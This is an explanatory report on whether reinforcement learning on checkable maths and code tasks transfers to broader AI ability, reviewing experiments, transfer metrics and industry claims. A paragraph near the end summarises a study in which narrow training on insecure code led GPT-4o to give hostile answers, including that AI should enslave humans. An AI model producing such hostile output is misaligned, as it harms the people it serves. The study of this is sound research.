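# Early signs that narrow reinforcement learning gains are becoming general AI capability

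## What would it mean for narrow training gains to become general ability?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token across a vast body of mostly human writing. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and a training program adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. Since late 2024 the companies have relied heavily on a kind of RL in which software does the scoring. Software can score mathematics and code more easily than almost anything else, so models have practised these most and become very good at them.

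Most work is hard to score automatically. No program can reliably grade a choice of research direction, a negotiating strategy or a novel. If training on problems that programs can check also makes models better at such work, progress in a few fields would bring progress in nearly all of them. Otherwise, each field would need its own training. Anyone who wants to detect this broader improvement early has to decide beforehand exactly what measurement would show it.

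### From first attempt to weight update

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a passage of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token, so no grader is needed. After each comparison, the program slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, classes this as imitation learning, since it pushes a model towards the patterns in human writing. In RL, the model gets only a problem and a score, and has to find its own way to a solution.

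Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task. The model gets a copy of a software project, taken when some of its tests were failing, and tools for reading files and running code. Together these make up the RL environment. The task adds an instruction to fix the bug and a grader, which here is a program that runs the tests. Suppose the project is a calendar that shows wrong dates after 29 February. On its first attempt, the model reads a few files, writes out some reasoning, changes one line and stops. When the grader runs the tests, the ones for leap years now pass but the ones for ordinary years fail, so the attempt earns a reward of 0.

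The model learns little from one failed attempt, so the training program starts many attempts, say 64, from identical copies of the project. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly by chance. If four of them pass every test and earn a reward of 1, while the other sixty earn 0, the average reward is 4/64, or 0.0625. In a simplified version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, each attempt's score is its reward minus that average, which gives about +0.94 for the four successes and −0.06 for the sixty failures.

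Then comes the update. For every token *a* in an attempt, the program calculates

∇θ log πθ(*a* | *s*) × Ψ

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for everything the model had as input when it produced the token, and πθ(*a* | *s*) for the probability it gave that token. The first factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the token more likely, and Ψ is the attempt's score. As Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a positive Ψ makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The program combines these results over all 64 attempts, adjusts the weights slightly and starts again. In the next round, perhaps six attempts pass. Training can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

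The whole attempt gets one score, so when it succeeds, the update strengthens every step. That includes habits that have nothing to do with calendars, such as going back after a mistake or splitting a problem into parts. Toner says both tactics should help far beyond mathematics and code. If narrow practice does produce general ability, it could plausibly do so through habits like these.

The procedure only works on a model that sometimes succeeds. If all 64 attempts fail, or all pass, every score is zero and the weights don't change. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent before they would use a task, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent. This dependence on prior skill fits Lambert's observation that RL for reasoning seems to have become viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards.

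The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It differs from the older RL from human feedback, in which a second model that has learned people's preferences does the scoring. By Lambert's account, the first models to use RLVR successfully were OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

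### Why mathematics and code came first

When people grade a model's attempts, RL is limited to as many attempts as a company can pay them to check, and hard problems need expensive graders. Toner points out that a test suite or a proof checker removes that limit and leaves computing power as the main constraint. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives three conditions for a task that a model can practise: someone can reset it for a new attempt, attempts are quick and easy enough to make in large numbers, and an automatic process can reward each one. The calendar task meets all three. Most mathematics problems need only a question and a way to check the answer, not an environment. AI companies also had commercial reasons to train models on code, since it sells well and they employ many people who can judge it.

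Whether a task is verifiable depends on how easily a result can be checked, not on whether there is one right answer. In Toner's example, whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet set constraints has no single right version, but checking the constraints is easy. So a field with many definite answers can still be poorly suited to reinforcement learning.

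The range of training tasks has since widened. Vendors now sell working replicas of Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg terminal, along with tasks to complete in them. Barber and Denain found typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and they cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. When there is no clear way to check the work, developers can have another language model judge it, though its judgments may not reflect the quality of the work.

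### The companies' bet

Dwarkesh Patel described the reasoning behind this spending in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). The companies expect a model that practises on millions of verifiable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, to acquire general problem-solving skills. It could then make progress on an open-ended job for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity, and would pick up an unfamiliar line of work within a single session from what it reads and tries. Patel calls it an "open empirical question" whether RLVR generalises that well.

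In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive compared RL with the pretraining of GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow stock of text, and getting better at that text helped little elsewhere. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the web and gained abilities that nobody had aimed for. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression. Amodei expects RL to generalise in the same way as it moves from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover every skill. He added that generalisation from verifiable to unverifiable work was already visible, but he gave no measurement of it in that exchange.

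Patel (2025) had earlier drawn the opposite lesson from the same purchases. If models were about to learn new jobs by themselves, "pre-baking" skills such as using a web browser or Excel would be pointless. But on Amodei's account, a company has to buy breadth before generalisation appears, just as GPT-2 needed a broad web scrape, so heavy spending is as consistent with the approach being about to succeed as with it failing. The spending also makes the outcome harder to interpret, because a model trained on thousands of environments will look broad whether or not its skills generalise.

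### Transfer and coverage

Transfer is improvement on tasks a model wasn't trained on, caused by training on others. Coverage is breadth that comes from training on each domain separately. If a model trained on code gets better at drafting contracts without having trained on any, that is transfer. If the company also bought two thousand contract tasks to train it on, the improvement is probably coverage, and gives little reason to expect the model to get better at planning a clinical trial. The two big questions in Toner's title reflect the same distinction. One is where else automatic grading can work, and the other is how far gains in graded areas spill over into the rest.

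A simple measure is the transfer ratio, the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on trained ones. If a round of RL raises coding scores by 20 points and the average score across held-out domains (fields the developer deliberately kept out of training) by 5, the ratio is 0.25. Pure coverage would give a ratio near zero. The ratio is hard for outsiders to calculate because they seldom know which tasks the developer trained on.

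OpenAI disclosed that it had trained Deep Research, its web research tool, using RL on new browsing datasets. Toner couldn't tell from this whether the company had found a way to grade browsing at large scale, which would be coverage. The other possibility was that a little browsing practice had been enough because the underlying model, o3, had already learned general skills from mathematics and code. That would be a mixture, in which a field gets some training of its own but far less than it would otherwise need. Her best guess in 2025 was that a much wider range of fields would follow this second pattern, each needing only a small, hand-made set of examples.

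### Two worlds that look alike

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* extends the contrast to AI progress as a whole. It describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. AI history has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models overtook specialised systems at one language task after another, though they had learned only to predict web text.

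It is hard to tell from test scores whether one general ability is driving progress or developers are improving many separate skills. Customers want one model that does many things, so developers may work on all of those skills at once, and the scores would then rise together much as they would if a single ability were improving. Epoch AI finds a dominant common factor in test scores, but either explanation could produce it.

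The forecasts differ because they depend on how models perform on tasks they weren't trained for. In the contingent world, someone has to fund every gain on every test, so breadth keeps growing only while investment does, and work that nobody can grade or simulate falls behind. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described such a future in a debate with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. In it, AI is extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a gap persists between that and the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalises in practice. In the deep world, gains also reach fields for which nobody built an environment, and cutting the budget for environments would matter much less. Gains might well appear where nobody is looking for them. For example,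 a company that trained only for code could find that its model had become better at persuasion or biology.

Reality may lie between the deep and contingent worlds, and the contingent world could still produce very capable AI. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to training on everything, given the data and computing power. But the difference matters a lot for early warning, because a new ability requires purchases, hiring and building graders in the contingent world but not in the deep one. Those steps take time and leave evidence that others can observe.

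### What would count as a jump

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet explained why a high score is weak evidence of generality. With unlimited training data, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a task, which hides how well it copes with anything new. Adding more tasks to the test doesn't help if the developers know them all in advance. New examples of a familiar task don't help much either. Chollet counts success on unseen levels of a known video game as merely local generalisation. His stricter standard is developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. He recommended testing for it with sets of tasks unknown to both.

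Generality also comes in degrees. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general in 2023, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that this two-way split was too coarse. They proposed five levels based on how many kinds of task a system masters, with the whole range of human cognitive work at the top. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) tie generality to reliability as well as breadth, so a model that succeeds only occasionally in every field does not qualify.

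A jump in generality is a fast rise in ability across many domains that received no training of their own. This means the developer supplied no RL tasks, graders or specially prepared data for those domains, though the model may still have met the subjects in pretraining, which touches on nearly everything people write about. To define "fast" and "many", the tester fixes a list of domains and two thresholds beforehand, a margin *m* and a share *p*. A jump has occurred if, in at least a share *p* of the domains, the yearly gain during the period in question (*r*) exceeds the yearly gain before it (*b*) by at least *m*. With 20 domains and *p* at 60 percent, at least twelve would have to speed up by that margin in the same period. If only three did, the more likely explanation would be that a few domains closely related to code had benefited.

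The values of *m* and *p* are a matter of judgement, and so is the list of domains. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) places systems on a spectrum according to how diverse the test's tasks are and how far they lie from what the system has already seen. A good list would score high on both. Better pretraining could raise scores in all twenty domains without any help from RL, so attributing the gains to RL requires testing the same model just before and just after its RL stage.

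### Four standards for an early signal

Nobody can confirm a jump from narrow gains to general ability until it has happened. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the jump occurs, and a useful one would meet four standards.

- It measures untrained skill. A coding score fails this however steeply it climbs. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that researchers care about the standard RL benchmarks only because of an unspoken promise that gains will carry over to some other, hidden problem. The indicator has to test that promise directly.
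- It moves early, which means long enough before broad ability arrives for a government or a company to do something. Lost jobs or soaring revenue might confirm a jump, but too late.
- It seldom raises false alarms. Coverage is the main source of these, since a company that buys environments for thirty industries will produce a rise in thirty fields with no transfer at all.
- Outsiders can read it. Regulators and independent researchers need to see the result, and also enough about the training to know what counts as untrained.

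Meeting one of these standards can make another harder to meet. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The developer is best placed to say which domains got no training, but it has an interest in the answer, and outsiders mostly can't check. Publishing the test tasks would let anyone repeat the measurement, but if developers then trained on those tasks, the scores would no longer measure untrained skill.

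## Do gains from training in one domain carry over to others?

Gains from training in one domain do carry over to others, but unevenly. RL on mathematics usually makes a model better at code as well. Gains in conversation are smaller, and some models get worse on legal, medical or financial questions. Researchers disagree about how much carries over, largely because they started from different models, made different comparisons and calculated the result differently.

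In most of their experiments, researchers take a model with public weights, train it in one domain, and test it before and after on domains they left out. Because they choose the training tasks, they know what the model wasn't trained on in that round.

### Mathematics, taught in two ways

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The training method was the best predictor of which ones had. Models trained by RL did better outside mathematics than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token, which is imitation, as in pretraining, but on much less text and more specialised text.

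Those models differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy by RL on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions to the same problems. Both copies improved on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, where the base model scored 13.0 percent, the imitation copy 52.0 percent and the RL copy 55.7 percent.

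The RL and imitation copies differed on everything else. RL raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, the base model scored 69.2, the RL copy 70.0 and the imitation copy 42.3. Of these two results, only the programming gain is transfer, because the RL copy barely improved on IFEval and looks good there only in comparison with the imitation copy.

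*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar split. Its models learned to produce mathematical counterexamples, which a program checked. Their scores on four standard benchmarks, none of which appeared in the training data, rose during the RL stage but not during the earlier imitation stage.

### Putting a number on transfer

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They sorted their tests into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning. For each group *g*, containing a set of tests B*g*, they took the average relative gain:

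ΔR*g* = (1 / |B*g*|) × Σ (R*b*model − R*b*base) / R*b*base

Here R*b* is the score on test *b*, before training (base) and after it (model), and the sum runs over every test in the group. The index for other reasoning is then

TIother (%) = (ΔRother / ΔRmath) × 100

and the index for non-reasoning tasks has the same form. Any value above zero counts as positive transfer.

Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 50 to 70 and its score on other tasks from 40 to 44. The relative gains are 40 percent (20/50) and 10 percent (4/40), so the index is 10/40, or 25 percent. The gains can also be measured as shares of the points left to gain, which were 50 in mathematics and 60 on the other tasks. They are then 40 percent (20/50) and about 7 percent (4/60), and the index falls to about 17 percent. In percentage points, the index is 4/20, or 20 percent. A rule that called for action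 above 22 percent would apply to this model under the first formula but not the other two, so whoever writes the rule has to choose the formula before seeing any results.

The index also depends heavily on the starting scores, as the "other reasoning" results from the Qwen3-14B experiment show. The figures in brackets are relative gains over the base model.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
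|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 (+31%) | 57.7 (+35%) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 (−26%) | 40.6 (+37%) |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 (+541%) | 65.4 (+511%) |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 (−7%) | 40.2 (+7%) |

For these scores, the paper's formula gives an index of about 84 for RL and 86 for imitation, though the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. The recalculated index puts imitation slightly ahead, even though imitation made the model worse on two of the four tests. This is because the base model did so badly on ACPBench that any competent score counts as a fivefold gain. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15 for RL and just below zero for imitation, which describes the results much better.

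A small gain in mathematics also distorts the index. Another imitation copy learned from solutions written without extended reasoning, and its mathematics average rose only from 27.7 to 32.3. Its index for other reasoning was 741.5, by far the highest in the experiment, because the formula divided by a number close to zero. Anyone using the index as a warning signal should set a minimum gain in the trained domain and check that no single test dominates the result.

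### Where transfer stops

The results in *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) were much less favourable to RL. The team compared 18 open RL-trained models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

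Results varied very widely around the averages. Outside the training domains, six of the 18 models improved. One gained 24 points, while another lost nearly 28. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domain they had trained on, so they had no gain to carry over and provide little evidence about transfer.

The team's own training runs are more informative. The team started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They trained three copies on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions. None of the copies improved significantly on the other two domains combined. The mathematics copy got better at code but worse at knowledge-intensive questions, which cancelled the benefit. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved at mathematics but, oddly, got worse in its own domain.

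Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps to a definite result, so practice at one helps with the other. A legal question may depend on conflicting evidence in a long document, and a medical question on different knowledge, so the two share little method. Longer training on mathematics didn't close the gap between trained and untrained domains, which widened and then levelled off.

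When they repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.41 points in other domains. The authors stress that the gap was again about five points, but for the question of transfer, it matters more that this model improved in other domains while the earlier one got worse.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation", which means predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 tasks from one domain at a time. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the models were trained on a different domain. Performance in logic, simulation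 and tables hardly improved without direct training. The researchers suspect this is because pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and RL of almost any kind helped the models use it.

The limits of transfer are clearest in logic. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and what they own. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with RL, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1 percent or less on such puzzles, so their training did not carry over. Cheng and colleagues' model of the same size, trained on all six domains, scored 39.4 percent, but this reflects direct training because zebra puzzles were part of its training data.

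Even among similar questions, gains can shrink as problems become less like those used in training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 problems with closely related content and sorted other problems into five bins by how much they differed in meaning from the training set. The model gained 7.25 points on the most similar bin and 5 on the middle one, but lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each bin held only 80 problems, so that loss amounts to about two problems, though results declined steadily from bin to bin and a smaller model followed the same pattern.

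Chen and colleagues also found that new questions from a familiar benchmark do not test transfer. A model trained on the practice problems of MATH, a standard set of competition questions, scored 74.04 percent on the test problems, while a model trained on the test problems scored 74.00 percent. Training on the test problems brought no advantage, so they are too similar to the practice problems to show whether gains extend beyond that material.

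### From puzzles to mathematics

The clearest case of skill carrying over to a domain left out of training comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. In Bridges, for example, the player links islands on a grid. The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so RL would have had almost nothing to reward. The team therefore first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model.

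They then tested the model on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct (pass@32). The model solved 16 percent before any puzzle training, 23 percent after imitation and 29 percent after RL. With a modified form of RL that gave extra reward for unusual but correct solutions, it solved 36 percent.

That is a large gain without any mathematics in the added training, but RL contributed only a modest part of it, the rise from 23 to 29 percent, which is six problems. The imitation stage may also have passed on habits learned from mathematics, because it used puzzle solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning models, which had been trained on mathematics. On two other mathematics tests, the modified RL added between 3 and 6 points to what imitation had achieved.

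*Reasoning Gym* (2025), which introduces a library of automatically generated training tasks, reports a similar effect in a model trained on algorithmic tasks, which improved substantially at algebra and geometry. But puzzles, algorithms and mathematics all reward careful step-by-step work, so these results don't test whether skill carries over to tasks of a different kind.

### Between checkable and open-ended tasks

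Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether gains transfer in both directions between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests through RL from human feedback, in which a reward model of people's preferences scored its responses.

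The two copies ended up almost equal at mathematics. On MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the base model scored 71.6, the mathematics copy 79.8 and the chat copy 79.2. They were almost equal at code too. On the programming test HumanEval, the base model scored 58.5, the mathematics copy 82.9 and the chat copy 82.3. The mathematics copy kept a small lead only on the hardest competition problems.

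The mathematics copy was far behind the chat copy in conversation. On AlpacaEval, where another language model compares responses, the base model won 4.3 percent of the time, the mathematics copy 29.9 percent and the chat copy 61.2 percent. Mathematics training thus produced about 45 percent of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it produced about 70 percent. A base model with 8 billion weights showed the same asymmetry. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but still put the chat copy well ahead.

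The reward model may explain why training on conversation improved mathematics more than training on mathematics improved conversation. It was trained on many human preferences, and people tend to prefer correct answers, so it may have rewarded sound reasoning without access to a reference answer. When Yin and colleagues used the same reward model to score mathematics prompts, the trained model did about as well on MATH500 as it had when the program scored them, but its AlpacaEval score rose only to 34.3. Conversation improved most when both the prompts and the scoring were open-ended. Whether frontier models have improved at open-ended professional work is a separate question, because their developers train them on much more than mathematics.

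### Why the conclusions differ

The amount of transfer measured depends heavily on the starting model. Huan and colleagues began with a base model, which can continue text but hasn't learned to answer a question in the expected form and then stop. Almost any further training can correct that and raise scores on many kinds of tests. This seems to have happened on ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 70 under all three kinds of training. One of these barely improved mathematics, so mathematical skill can't explain the rise. Hu and colleagues mostly began with models that could already respond to instructions, so this gain wasn't available, and they found much less transfer.

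Better answering habits explain only part of the gains, though. Yin and colleagues also started from a base model, and checked why it got MATH500 problems wrong. Before training, only 1.8 percent of its responses were badly formatted answers. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. Huan and colleagues judged RL favourably partly because the copies trained by imitation lost old skills. Hu and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, so a model that only kept its old skills showed no gain. The earlier version is the right comparison for early warning, because keeping a skill doesn't broaden a model's abilities.

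The experiments support transfer between kinds of formal, step-by-step reasoning, but give much weaker support for transfer from there to fields that depend on specialised knowledge or judgement. Hu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues both found that training on mathematics helped with code. The disagreement is mainly about knowledge-heavy fields, where even Huan and colleagues' RL-trained copy of the model gained just 2.6 points on medical questions.

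### What might be carrying over

Habits of reasoning, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, may be one thing that carries over. Maniparambil and colleagues looked for these habits using a classifier that labels each passage of a model's reasoning as one of nine moves, such as computing, checking, hypothesising or backtracking. After imitating puzzle solutions, the model began to use moves in mathematics that it had rarely used there before. For example, it checked its work an average of four times per attempt, up from 0.1.

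RL then raised checks to 5.6 per attempt and doubled the length of unbroken runs of computing and checking. But hypothesising fell by 70 percent and backtracking by 80 percent, probably because the model had become good enough at the puzzles to go straight to a solution. The bonus for unusual solutions restored much of both, and the mathematics score rose from 29 to 36 percent. This is decent evidence that these habits matter, although the bonus may have changed other things too. The results also mean that ordinary RL can weaken habits that would help with an unfamiliar problem.

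Another possible explanation is that RL mostly helps a model use abilities it already had. Yin and colleagues found that training on 1,000 chat prompts raised a model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and it is hard to see how a model could learn much new mathematics from those prompts. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. In such cases, the training only had to bring out mathematical ability the models already had.

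The usual test of whether RL expands the range of problems a model can solve is to allow many attempts at each one. If RL raises the success rate on a single attempt but the original model solves just as many problems given hundreds of tries, RL has made the model more reliable without expanding that range. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that standard RL did not change the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that the result depended on the task and the size of the model. On AIME, their smaller model lost its advantage over the base model at 64 attempts, while the larger one kept it. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining text, RL expanded the range of problems both models could solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues conclude that RL can teach a model a method it lacked, but only if the training is well designed.

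Training that brings out existing ability can raise scores in many fields quickly, but the gains stop once the model is using what it already knows. Training that teaches new methods that work across fields would not have this limit. Testers looking for a jump in generality should therefore report success over many attempts as well as success on a single attempt. But Cheng and colleagues warn against reading too much into the many-attempt figure, because it changes with how randomly the model picks its tokens.

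Huan and colleagues propose a further mechanism, which explains why RL does less harm to old skills than imitation does, but not how it could create new ones. RL adjusts what the model already tends to write, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's text. The team measured how far each method shifted the model's token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. On IFEval prompts it was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after imitation of solutions without extended reasoning. When asked to write a short resignation email, a model trained by imitation filled its output with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematical argument.

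### Averages can hide the hardest problems

A model's average score on untrained tasks can rise without any progress on the difficult ones. For example, a model might solve 60 of a test's 100 problems half the time and never solve the other 40, which gives it an average of 30 percent. If training raises its success rate on those 60 problems from 50 to 80 percent, its average rises to 48 percent, even though it still never solves the other 40.

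RL makes this outcome likely, because problems that the model never solves don't change its weights. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a model keeps improving on problems it can already sometimes solve and stops learning from the rest. Larger batches of problems and longer training do not break this cycle, but methods that give the model some help can. For instance, *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* adds a hint to any problem that the model never solves, naming the relevant idea without giving away the solution.

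Chen and colleagues found that models with similar average scores can differ in how well they handle particular difficulty levels. They trained five models, each on a different difficulty level of MATH problems, and tested all of them on every level. The overall averages were nearly identical, between 78.6 and 80.1 percent. But on the easiest level, the model trained on it beat the average of the other four by 2.6 points, while on the hardest level, the model trained on it led by 9.1. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems did much less well on hard ones.

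The benefits of training on hard problems don't seem to spread to easier problems in other domains. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier problems from their mathematics training, the AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, fell from 82.3 to 73.1. A useful transfer test would report results by difficulty in each domain and give the most weight to problems that the model had never solved before training.

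### Does a wider range of environments help?

Amodei has said that Anthropic buys so many environments because it expects training on a wide range of tasks to help its models generalise. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, keeping the total number of attempts constant, and testing each copy on fields that none of the environments cover. If the transfer ratio rose with the number of environments, the result would support Anthropic's expectation.

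Cheng and colleagues trained models on six domains together and included two tests that were not part of those domains, IFEval and LiveBench, a mixed set of questions. At 7 billion weights, the six-domain model scored 35.8 on IFEval and 18.6 on LiveBench. The best of the more narrowly trained models scored 39.6 and 19.8, so training on more domains brought no advantage. At 32 billion weights, the six-domain model tied on IFEval and led on LiveBench by 34.3 to 28.8. However, LiveBench includes some mathematics, code and logic questions, which overlap with the training domains, and different teams trained the rival models, so this is only a hint that larger models benefit more from varied training.

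*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a much larger model, has the most relevant comparison from an AI developer. DeepSeek used an AI agent to build 1,827 synthetic environments containing 4,417 tasks. In one task, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou using tools that look up hotels, restaurants and attractions. It cannot visit the same city twice, and it has to spend less on meals if it books an expensive hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy for a program to check. RL on these synthetic tasks alone improved the model's scores on outside tests of tool use, whereas RL on code and web search alone did not.

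The number of tasks is unlikely to explain this, since DeepSeek's full training mix had about 25,000 code tasks and 50,000 search tasks, many times the number of synthetic ones. But the synthetic tasks are also more like the tests, because both require the model to satisfy a detailed request by calling unfamiliar functions in the right order. DeepSeek compared different kinds of environment, not different numbers of the same kind, so the result can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of resembling the tests.

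The same doubt applies to the results of Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Agent World Model*. They generated 1,000 synthetic environments based on everyday situations, each with its own database and tools, and trained agents only in those. The agents improved on three outside benchmarks, so the gains carried over to unseen environments, but those benchmarks also test tool use.

More data of one kind appears to do little. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, General-Reasoner-4B was trained on checkable questions from many subjects. It had 46 times as many questions as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, but its AlpacaEval score of 30.3 was about the same. The limited evidence therefore favours different kinds of task over more tasks, and none of it shows transfer rising steadily as environments are added.

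Companies that sell training tasks report stronger effects. One of them, Mercor, supplies AI developers with tasks written by professionals. In April 2026, its researcher Isaac Robinson published *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, which describes training GLM-4.7, a large open model, on office work in law, consulting and corporate finance. Robinson reports gains of 8.0 points on Toolathlon, a test of multi-step software use; 5.7 on APEX, Mercor's own test of professional reasoning; and 7.7 on GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Scores on general benchmarks stayed flat.

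Performance improved more in medicine, which the training didn't include, than in consulting, and fell slightly in finance, which the training did include. Robinson attributes the gain in medicine to better working habits, such as keeping important details in the final answer. In one diagnostic task, the original model recommended a colonoscopy without specifying biopsies, while the trained model specified them.

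Mercor has a commercial interest in this result and would have had little reason to publish a failure. The GDPval figure comes from a single run. Robinson also did not report training the model on an equal amount of unrelated work, which would show whether the professional tasks in particular caused the gain. Even so, this is one of the few tests that start with a strong model and look at work outside mathematics and code. An independent group could repeat it, and a similar gain in medicine would be much better evidence of transfer than another case of training on puzzles improving algebra.

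### When conduct changes but skill does not

Narrow training can also alter a model's behaviour far beyond the task, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o by imitation on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then began giving hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The training made GPT-4o more inclined to write hostile text, which it could already do. Transfer of skill would instead require it to succeed at tasks it used to fail. The broad change did not appear when the researchers used similar code but the user's request gave a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently generalised a disposition that the examples implied, rather than competence at writing insecure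 code.

### How far small models can stand for large ones

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights and very little training by industry standards. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs took 20 to 27 GPU-hours. By contrast, DeepSeek spent more than a tenth of its pretraining cost on RL for V3.2. Behaviors that take a long time to develop might never appear in the small runs. But Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained domains widened with more training, so longer runs don't necessarily transfer better.

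Results on model size are mixed too. In Cheng and colleagues' study, RL expanded the range of problems the larger model could solve more than it did for the smaller one, but transfer between domains followed very similar patterns in both. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the trained domain but did not gain correspondingly more outside it. Extending either trend to a frontier model would be guesswork.

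Another weakness is the heavy reliance on Qwen. Qwen was pretrained on a lot of mathematics, and its mathematics scores rise under almost any kind of RL, which isn't always true of other model families. A rise in its mathematics score after training on something else is therefore weak evidence that a general skill has spread. The gains with OLMo and Llama are better evidence, but there are fewer of them.

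Small models are most useful for comparing methods and studying how transfer works, since researchers can repeat a run with one thing changed. Researchers can't use them to determine a frontier model's transfer ratio, because a frontier model has already been trained on thousands of kinds of task and has few of the easy gains left that a base model gets from its first round of RL. Yin and colleagues also tested only single responses without extended reasoning, whereas frontier models now work on tasks for hours. Only a frontier model's developer could measure its transfer ratio, by leaving several fields out of a full-scale RL run.

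## Are models improving on work that no automatic check can score?

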